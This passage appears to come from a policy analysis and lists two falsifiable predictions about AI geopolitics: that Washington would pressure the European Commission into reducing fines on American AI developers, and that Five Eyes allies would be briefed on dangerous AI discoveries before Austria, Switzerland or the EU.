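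4. If the European Commission fines an American developer heavily over how it built or tested a model, Washington will threaten European trade, and the Commission will reduce or postpone the fine. Leicht's argument would be in trouble if the Commission collected the money in full and the developer changed its practice worldwide.

5. If American agencies learn of another dangerous AI discovery before the public does, Britain and the other Five Eyes countries will hear of it before Austria, Switzerland or the European Union, however any of them has voted on AI. This would be wrong if Washington briefed Brussels at the same time as London, or left New Zealand out because of its support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Classified briefings are hard to observe, but British officials told reporters in December, within a day of the American announcement, how they had learned of the discovery.
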